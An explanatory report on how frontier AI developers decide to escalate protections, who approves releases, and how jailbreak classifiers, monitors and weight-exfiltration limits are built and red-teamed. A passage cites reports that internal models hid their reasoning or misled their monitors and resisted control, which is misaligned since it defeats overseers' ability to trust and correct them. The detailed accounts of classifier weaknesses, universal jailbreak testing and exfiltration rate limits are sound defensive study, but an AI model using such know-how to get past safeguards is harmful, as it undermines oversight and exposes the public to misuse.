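Three months before Opus 4, the same kind of trial had led to the opposite decision. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 in two trials, one with its own employees and one with outside participants, and gave participants 12 hours over two days. The outside group scored 24% ± 9% without the model and 50% ± 21% with it. The employees scored 27% ± 9% without it and 57% ± 20% with it. In both trials, scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model as without it.

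Before the trials, Anthropic had registered that it would treat an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of ASL-3 ability. Neither group's average came near 80%, although one employee scored 91%. No participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures, and the company concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

The statistics don't fully explain why one model passed and the other didn't. If the ± figures are 95% margins, the interval for the outside group runs from about 1.2 to 3.7 and also includes 2.8. Anthropic based its confidence in clearing Sonnet 3.7 on the whole set of tests and on the errors in the plans. Anthropic also said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3, and it sped up work on the classifiers.

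Deloitte later revised its rubric, and Sonnet 3.7's uplift fell from 2.1 to 1.53 times even though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic kept its lower level of concern at 2.8 times. If the revision had reduced Opus 4's result in the same proportion, its uplift under the old rubric would have been about 3.5 times, well above that level. Nobody can know whether the proportion would have been the same, but a company that changes its rubric should recalculate its levels of concern or explain why they still apply.

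### ChatGPT agent and the problem of small steps

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without a trial of this kind and without a dramatic result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported these main findings:

- On virology troubleshooting questions, the model did no better than earlier ones, though all of them beat the human average.
- On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert.
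- On hands-on knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%).
- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while the older o3 model averaged 1.5.

Seven biosecurity experts then spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. They saw substantial uplift, mainly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details in its answers that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The High threshold, however, concerns novices, who the experts thought would still need practical skills and judgement.

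OpenAI escalated because its earlier models were already on the edge of High and each new one was a little better. It believed that several such improvements together could push a model past the threshold, even if each looked minor on its own.

This solves a real problem but makes the decision hard to check. An outsider can see that ChatGPT agent was slightly better than o3, but not why this improvement called for a High classification when the previous one didn't. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI's framework uses, would show the accumulated change.

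### A trial in a real laboratory

All of these tests measured what people or models could write. The main doubt about them concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. The experts Anthropic consulted generally considered it important, but some thought others overstated how much of a barrier it was. Anthropic said it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translated into real-world uplift.

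In a randomized trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to do biological laboratory work either with AI models or with the internet alone. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. In an analysis chosen after the trial, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical individual task about 1.4 times as likely. Because that analysis was post hoc, it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

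At face value, this is far from the 2.53 times in Anthropic's planning trial. The gap suggests that written tests can overstate how much a model helps someone who has to do the work by hand. High scores on virology questions alone therefore don't show that novices have become dangerous.

However, the trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. With two groups of nearly equal size, the percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. A standard calculation from those counts gives a ratio of 0.8, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. Small gains on single tasks can also compound. The interval includes a gain of 1.4 times, which would multiply the chance of finishing a chain of three independent steps by about 2.7 if it applied at each step.

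The participants also used models from mid-2025. The result suggests that the protections for ChatGPT agent and Opus 4 may have come before they were strictly necessary, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. OpenAI still treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and it has left open the possibility of changing that classification after more laboratory trials.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

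Cybersecurity skills can be tested more directly than the ability to help make biological weapons, because testers can ask a model to break into a real program on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds. They can't test a model's help with biological weapons by having someone make a real one.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it told the public the next day. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary and released no scores.

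On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and it described evidence of three kinds.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was the weakest evidence because of the risk of contamination. The replacement benchmark, which reduced that risk, contains 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra succeeded in 39.0% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, in 11.5%. Astra also used far fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Because the sample is small, the margin of error on Astra's score is about 21 points either way if these flaws are representative of all such flaws. The gap between the models is more reliable than either score because both were tested on the same flaws.

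During this test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. These findings are better evidence than the score because Astra could not have memorised a published account of the flaws. They also fit the definition of Critical much more closely than the benchmark does.

The expert assessments of a browser and an operating system went further. Astra attacked the browser from a web page and was able to run commands on the computer itself. On the operating system, it used an ordinary user's account to gain full control of the machine. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence.

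The published findings are strong evidence that Astra can do this kind of work, but weaker evidence of how widely it can do it. The Critical threshold requires success in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described results on a browser, part of a browser and an operating system. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, and OpenAI may have had further evidence, but it still took judgement to conclude that these successes amounted to "many".

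OpenAI placed Astra below the Critical level in biology because the model missed the marks on all four tests that the company now uses for that level. OpenAI had set three of those marks with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, and it described them as preliminary and difficult to set. Because the conclusion depends on low scores, it is reliable only if the testing brought out what Astra can do.

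### The precautionary rule as a comparison of two errors

When the evidence is unclear, a company can make two mistakes. It can protect a model that didn't need it, which costs money, delays releases and blocks legitimate work. Or it can leave a dangerous model without protection. The precautionary rule weighs these errors by how likely and how costly they are:

Escalate if p × H > C

The company should escalate once p is greater than C / H, where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, H is the harm that the protections would avert if it has, and C is the cost of the protections, including the cost to users.

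Suppose, using invented numbers, that without protections a model past the threshold would add a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Suppose also that the protections would prevent 60% of that harm and cost $60 million a year.

| Expected yearly cost | Model has crossed | Model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | $460 million ($400 million remaining harm, $60 million protections) | $60 million |
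| Do not escalate | $1,000 million | Nothing |

In this example, H is $600 million and C is $60 million, so the company should escalate if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. For Opus 4, if the ± figures are 95% margins, the uplift trial alone gives roughly a one in three chance that the true ratio was above 2.8. This shows how a result below the level of concern can still justify protections, although the chance that the model had crossed the real threshold could be different, because a written plan is only a proxy.

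The rule also shows when escalation is the wrong response. If the protections prevented only 5% of the harm, H would be $50 million, which is less than their cost, so no probability would justify them. The company would have to find better protections or withhold the model. More expensive measures need stronger evidence. A halt in development that cost $500 million and prevented all of the harm would be better than doing nothing only if the probability were above 50%, and it would also have to be better than the cheaper protections.

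A company has good reason to add protections before it finishes testing, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. It can remove a filter if later tests show the model doesn't need it, but it can't take back dangerous help the model has already given. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar argument about ChatGPT agent in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025). He couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

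Nobody knows p or H precisely, and companies have not published their estimates. A company also has a reason to underestimate H, because it pays much of the cost of protections while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. If it counts only its own losses, it will escalate too late.

### Does "cannot rule out" ever end?

Critics can fairly object that a company can say "cannot rule out" about almost any capable model, and can keep saying it indefinitely. The phrase applies whether the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 2% or 60%, so a company can use it to appear careful without committing to a finding. If every new model receives the same label, the public learns nothing from it.

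OpenAI's record in biology gives this objection some support, because treating models as High as a precaution became its normal practice over 14 months. It did this for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and then for GPT-5, and it still described the treatment as precautionary for Astra in September 2026.

Anthropic's rule distinguished between two models released together, since the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. OpenAI was at first uncertain about Astra but reached a finding within weeks, because it could watch the model find and exploit previously unknown security flaws. In biology, the decisive evidence would be a large laboratory trial with current models, but companies will have released newer ones by the time the results are available.

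Keeping protections in place for a long time is reasonable if p stays above C / H, and the burden of protections may well fall enough to keep them on every model. In that case, the company should say that long-term protection is its policy instead of presenting each case as a new uncertainty. If it expects to settle the question, it can publish a rough range for the probability, the result that would settle it either way, and a date for the next review. Anthropic left open the option of lifting the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4, but it didn't give a date or say what result would be enough.

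## Who decides inside the company

At the large developers, the people who test a model don't decide whether to release it. Their findings go to a senior reviewer or committee, then to whoever has the authority to launch, and sometimes to the board of directors.

### OpenAI

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. Most of the text dated back to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company was still applying the framework when it classified Astra on 1 September. Under the April 2025 edition, a finding passes through these steps:

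1. The test team runs automated evaluations and compares the results with scores that OpenAI chose beforehand as signs of a crossed threshold. It submits a Capabilities Report, which also covers anything that affects how to read the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as expert probing or laboratory work.
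3. For a model that has crossed, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
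6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot block a release or "filibuster" a decision, because the company's framework lets the leadership decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. Only the board can stop a chief executive who wants to release a model, but the framework doesn't require the board's approval before a launch.

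OpenAI promises to document the reports that the SAG receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. It does not specifically promise to record why the leadership rejected a recommendation, although an investigator would most want that explanation after an accident.

Critics criticized the lack of a veto early on. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the framework, proposed requiring four groups to approve a risky release and letting each of them halt work in an emergency. The post compared the existing arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but could not stop.

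OpenAI's worry about filibustering has some merit, since a committee with a veto could block a model by never finishing its review. But a company can deal with that by setting a deadline for the review. It could also let the chief executive overrule a negative finding, but only in writing and with notice to the board before the launch. A veto would be weaker if the chief executive could replace the people who held it.

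### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied to Claude Opus 4, gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior staff member who oversees the policy. Testers set out their case in a capability report. If the two decided to release the model, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

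The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of the company's directors. The policy gave the Trust a right to be told about a release but no vote on it, so its influence came mainly from choosing directors. The officer's independence was also limited. Jared Kaplan, who held the post in 2025, was a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer.

Google DeepMind uses councils to decide whether some models can be released. Under the February 2025 edition of its framework, a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level for misuse could become generally available only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework named three possible bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety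 Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It didn't say who sat on them or who could overrule them.

| Company and edition | Who can block a release | Who can overrule | What staff must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate; the board | The board can reverse the chief executive's decision | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report; the SAG's decision and reasoning |
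| Anthropic, 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide together | No procedure for a single release; the board has its ordinary authority over the company | Capability report; safeguards report if the model needs stronger protections |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The responsible council | Not specified | Response plan after an alert; safety case before general release |

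Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since, so the details may have changed. As written, Google DeepMind's rule gave its reviewers the most power, because a release needed their approval. It is also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because they can't tell whether the council's members also run the products they review.

### The warning about Claude Sonnet 3.7

A 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Dario Amodei described one such decision. In mid-February of that year, a few days before the planned release of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Amodei received a message on Slack. Senior members of the safety team were worried that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

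The timing was bad for the company because competitors were rushing to release their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

Anthropic's frontier red team, the staff who probe new models for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. The team worked from a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consulting company, while Amodei joined by video. They offered to work through the nights and finish within 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take the time to test more rigorously.

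The work took almost a week. The team concluded that the model was less capable than staff had feared, and Anthropic released it under its existing ASL-2 protections, slightly later than planned. Amodei called the delay "painful".

The chief executive listened to the staff because they could reach him directly and he was willing to postpone the launch. The offer to finish in 72 hours shows how a deadline can weaken a test even when nobody orders staff to hurry. A better procedure would set the minimum testing time before anyone raises a concern, so that tired staff don't have to negotiate it days before a launch.

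The story is limited evidence. Much of it comes from Amodei, and the retesting produced the result that suited the company. It shows that Anthropic would accept a delay of about a week, but the company didn't have to withhold a finished model for months.

### Who pays for a delay

The people who decide whether to release a model are also responsible for the company's revenue, next investment round and competitive position. If they hold a model back, the business suffers immediately, while the accident they hoped to prevent might never have happened anyway.

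Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough estimate of what a week's delay could have cost in the Sonnet 3.7 case. By April 2025, the company was on track for $2 billion in annual revenue, double the rate of four months earlier, which works out to growth of about 4% a week (2^(1/17.3) ≈ 1.04). If a week's delay had pushed all of that growth back by a week, Anthropic would have been earning about 4% less at any given date, or roughly $80 million a year at the April rate. The true cost was probably much lower, because most of the growth didn't depend on when one model launched.

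By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how they had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic has since gone public, and its prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

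Some insiders say these pressures affect decisions. In an article about a resignation at Anthropic, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks, who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

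Companies sometimes delay work for safety even when they have incentives not to. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged that this had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But outsiders seldom hear about it when a company considers a delay and rejects it.

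Safety staff have a milder form of the same conflict if they own shares in the company. A company can reduce the problem by giving a vote to someone who has no sales targets and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, and by making sure that person can't be fired for how they vote.

### What employees told Axios in November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

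The sources said that the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

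Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to the delay in pretraining a recent model.

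More than two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind, and the concerns about hidden reasoning are specific enough for outside evaluators to investigate. But the sources are not a random sample of staff, so their number doesn't show how common the view is. The fear about profits is a prediction, which is weaker evidence than a case in which an executive overruled a safety team. Decision records would help settle the matter by showing how often the leadership rejected a recommendation and why.

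Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### Channels for disagreement

OpenAI's framework allows any employee to report a possible violation, or a concern about how the company is applying the framework, under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. The company has committed to tracking and investigating these reports and correcting the problems it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, which they need to challenge a decision usefully. OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details from the summary.

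If a new danger emerges suddenly, OpenAI can ask the SAG for an urgent review, and the group's chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with leadership.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

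Channels like these work best when someone has broken a rule, but many of the fears Mills reported concern decisions that might be wrong without breaking any rule. An employee who thinks the company has misjudged a model has no violation to report, so the release process needs a way for employees to object. For example, the chief executive could ask the testers for a written opinion before deciding, and the company could send any objection to the board unedited. Legal protection for whistleblowers matters most when these internal routes fail.

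### What a decision record should contain

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it had not yet reached.

A record of a release decision can be much shorter than a safety case. It needs the name of the person who decided, the date, and four kinds of content:

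| Part | What to write down | How it would apply to Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The version tested, the results beside the marks set in advance, and the known weaknesses of the tests | The results before and after the warning, and what the extra week of testing added |
| Dissent | Each objection in the objector's own words, the reply, and whether the objector still disagrees | The safety team's message to Amodei, and whether each person who raised the concern accepted the outcome |
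| Conditions of release | The safeguards that must be working, who may use the model, and what would make the company withdraw it | ASL-2 protections, and the findings that would have required ASL-3 |
| Next review | A date, and any events that would bring it forward | A date for repeating the tests, or earlier if testers found a better way to bring out the model's abilities |

The decision-maker should sign the record before the launch, because people tend to remember their doubts differently once they know how a release turned out. If the decision-maker rejects a recommendation, the record should include the reason and go to the board the same day.

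A review date has little force if nothing happens when the company misses it. The company could let the approval expire, so that it has to make a new decision to keep offering the model. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI already requires research jobs in which models act as agents to be linked to an approved safety case. A company could similarly restrict access to a released model automatically when its approval expires, with enough warning for customers who rely on it.

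## Choosing protections against misuse and theft, and testing them

An escalation usually adds two kinds of protection. Safeguards against misuse limit what people can get from the model while it runs on the company's computers. Security controls protect the weights from theft.

### The attack ASL-3 was built to stop

Before choosing protections, a company must decide which attackers to plan for. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes someone with basic technical training who works for weeks or months and asks the model dozens of questions. To keep getting answers, that person would need a universal jailbreak that left the answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic therefore focused on making such jailbreaks hard to find and on repairing its safeguards quickly when someone found one.

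Anthropic noted that when Opus 4 launched, the new classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company also admitted that it had less protection against an attacker who needs only a little help, such as someone who gets a complete plan in one session and carries it out alone. It thought this kind of attack was less likely but wasn't certain.

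A narrow filter interrupts few legitimate users, so few people have a reason to look for a way around it.

### The layers against misuse

Developers begin by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it is weak on its own. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that publicly known universal jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most AI models.

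Real-time classifiers check a conversation as it happens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the type that Anthropic later used for ASL-3. The researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model uses the list to write thousands of harmful and harmless example conversations, and the researchers translate and rephrase these to add variety. They then train one classifier on the examples to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers. The second classifier updates its score with every token and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

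Offline detection happens after the conversation, so its classifier can be larger and more accurate than one that has to keep up with a live answer, but it can't block what the user has already read. It is mainly used to find jailbreaks that the live system missed. Anthropic also hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and it runs a bug bounty that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic calculates that a skilled tester who needs 50 hours to find a high-quality one would earn $520 an hour.

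Account-level limits deal with people who repeatedly try to misuse a model. At OpenAI, an account that collects enough warnings gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can give each of their users an identifier, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

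The last layer is rapid repair. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. To test this, the company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks and split them by date. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, but deploying it could take days. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, retraining also raised the share wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%.

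### OpenAI's cyber safeguards, from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

OpenAI uses similar layers against hacking, where it is harder to tell good uses from bad. A security engineer fixing a flaw often has to show that an attack on it works, and a criminal may ask for the same attack.

OpenAI says it has strengthened these safeguards with every launch since GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. After GPT-5.5, it began training its models on more realistic hacking tasks to teach them to avoid dangerous actions as well as dangerous answers. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which examine the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful material is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

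A two-stage monitor covers every conversation. A fast classifier passes anything about biology, chemistry or hacking to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answers with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

According to OpenAI, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. That figure doesn't show how much of the activity was harmful. OpenAI acknowledged that the change inconvenienced ordinary users, and it let them resend blocked requests to a less capable model.

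For Astra, OpenAI improved the model's refusals and the monitor's ability to connect requests across conversations. It also trained a stricter version of the refusal rules, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under those rules, the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would do for other users. OpenAI also added monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model itself.

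### Protecting the weights

ASL-3 added more than 100 security controls. Three of them show how the system works.

Two-party authorization means nobody can get to the weights alone. An employee who needs access must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically, so a criminal who takes over one employee's account still has to deceive someone else into approving access to the weights.

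Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting, which lets employees' computers run only approved programs. Ordinary antivirus programs block software they recognise as dangerous, but allowlisting can also stop malware that nobody has seen before.

The third control, which Anthropic considers the most specific to AI, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a low limit makes copying them slow, which gives security staff time to notice.

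Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, so its files take up two terabytes. Suppose also that security staff have a 10% chance of noticing the theft on each day that a thief spends copying the files.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Chance of detection before the copy is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 0.2% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 18% |
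| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 86% |

The company can't set the limit as low as it likes, because customers' answers have to leave the same computers. Sending 10,000 people 50 tokens a second each, at about four bytes a token, takes 16 megabits a second, which is more than the lowest limit in the table. The company also has to allow for compression. If a thief could shrink the files to a quarter of their size, sending them out would take 4.6 days instead of 18.5, and the chance of detection would fall to 39%.

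These limits don't protect small secrets, such as passwords or a page of notes on a training method, or stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection.

### Which thieves ASL-3 is meant to stop

The security standard is meant to stop politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most employees. It is also meant to stop government hackers when they use broad methods that don't target Anthropic in particular.

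The standard isn't meant to stop either government programmes that specifically target Anthropic or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Since a 2025 change, it also doesn't cover theft by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. These employees are best placed to steal the weights, although two-party authorization should make it harder for any of them to act alone.

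Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it judged that a model at this level wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. A government with its own weapons scientists, for example, already has the basic knowledge the model could provide. But a government that stole the weights could also lose, sell or publish them, making them available to the novices that ASL-3 is meant to stop. Anthropic thought this was unlikely, partly because it expected to notice if someone made the model widely available, though by then it might be impossible to recover every copy.

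For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints (copies saved during training) and isolated them more strictly. Like Anthropic, it also restricts outgoing data.

Outsiders have much less evidence about protections against theft than about protections against misuse, such as Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early design and that it hires people to attack its systems, but it gave no results from this work.

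### Testing the classifiers

Companies usually test protections by paying skilled people to break them. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To earn the full reward, a tester had to use one method to get the model to answer ten dangerous questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of testing, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

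The prototype was too strict for normal use, so the researchers trained a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

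One report in the first test looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error, so testers should attack the complete product.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed an average of 50 hours each.

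Their jailbreaks also made the model less useful. Averaged over the eight questions, the successful answers earned about 69% as many points as an unprotected model's answers, though on one question they scored slightly higher. The testers had a reason to move on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have done better if they had continued.

None of this tested the classifiers that protected Opus 4. Those were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer legitimate questions, which could have made them weaker. The company therefore ran automated tests on the release candidate, which blocked 98.3% of a set of successful earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for the older system. The result is reassuring about known attacks, but it can't show how long a skilled person would need to find a new one.

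### The next generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the original design. One classifier saw the question and the other saw the answer, so neither could judge the two together. The new design replaces both with an "exchange classifier" that reads the whole conversation.

This was safer but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a small classifier that passed only suspicious conversations to the larger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. This adds almost nothing to the running cost because it uses numbers the model has already produced.

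In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
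| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | None | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | None | 0.050% |

The large savings make it much easier for a company to keep the protection on permanently. The evidence that the new design is safer is weaker. If it had the same rate of serious vulnerabilities as the original, testers would be expected to find about four in 198,000 attempts. They found one, and a result that low would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests.

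The size of the improvement for ordinary users also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, a reduction of almost 90%. But when they measured the older design themselves, its rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction was about a third.

It is also risky to read too much into a test in which nobody succeeds. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour of work had the same chance of success, the true rate of discovery could still be as high as about one per 580 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 hours of work would turn up about 17 on average.

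Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If testers find no jailbreak, a company should therefore treat that as evidence of what those testers could do in the time they had. It should also have the system tested by at least one team with more skill, better tools and more time than the attackers it is worried about.

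### What 91.5% means for Astra

The most widely reported figure about Astra's safeguards is that it refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI tested the model alone, without its classifiers or other production safeguards. The test was also hard, because OpenAI had used AI attackers to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed.

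The choice of prompts probably exaggerates the gap between the models. Sol faced attacks designed to beat models like it, while Astra had trained against one of the attackers that wrote them. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

A given refusal rate also offers less protection when an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 36% (1 − 0.915⁵). At Sol's rate, it would be 93%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also tests the model against attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the defence as successful only if every attempt fails.

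OpenAI then attacked the full system, including the classifiers. Jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models did not produce working attacks on ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark. Searches for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of the automated testing used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip.

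Four private companies also tested the safeguards. None found a jailbreak that both got past OpenAI's rules and left the model able to do the task. They had an advantage over ordinary users because OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, so their failure is fairly strong evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find.

SecureBio's results for biology were more mixed. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% instead of 99%. So Astra became safer partly by being less helpful to biologists. If their harmless requests resembled SecureBio's, the share refused would have risen from about 1 in 100 to almost 1 in 20.

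### Why the layers may not multiply

Companies layer their protections so that if one misses an attack, another may catch it, an approach they call defence in depth. OpenAI says no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

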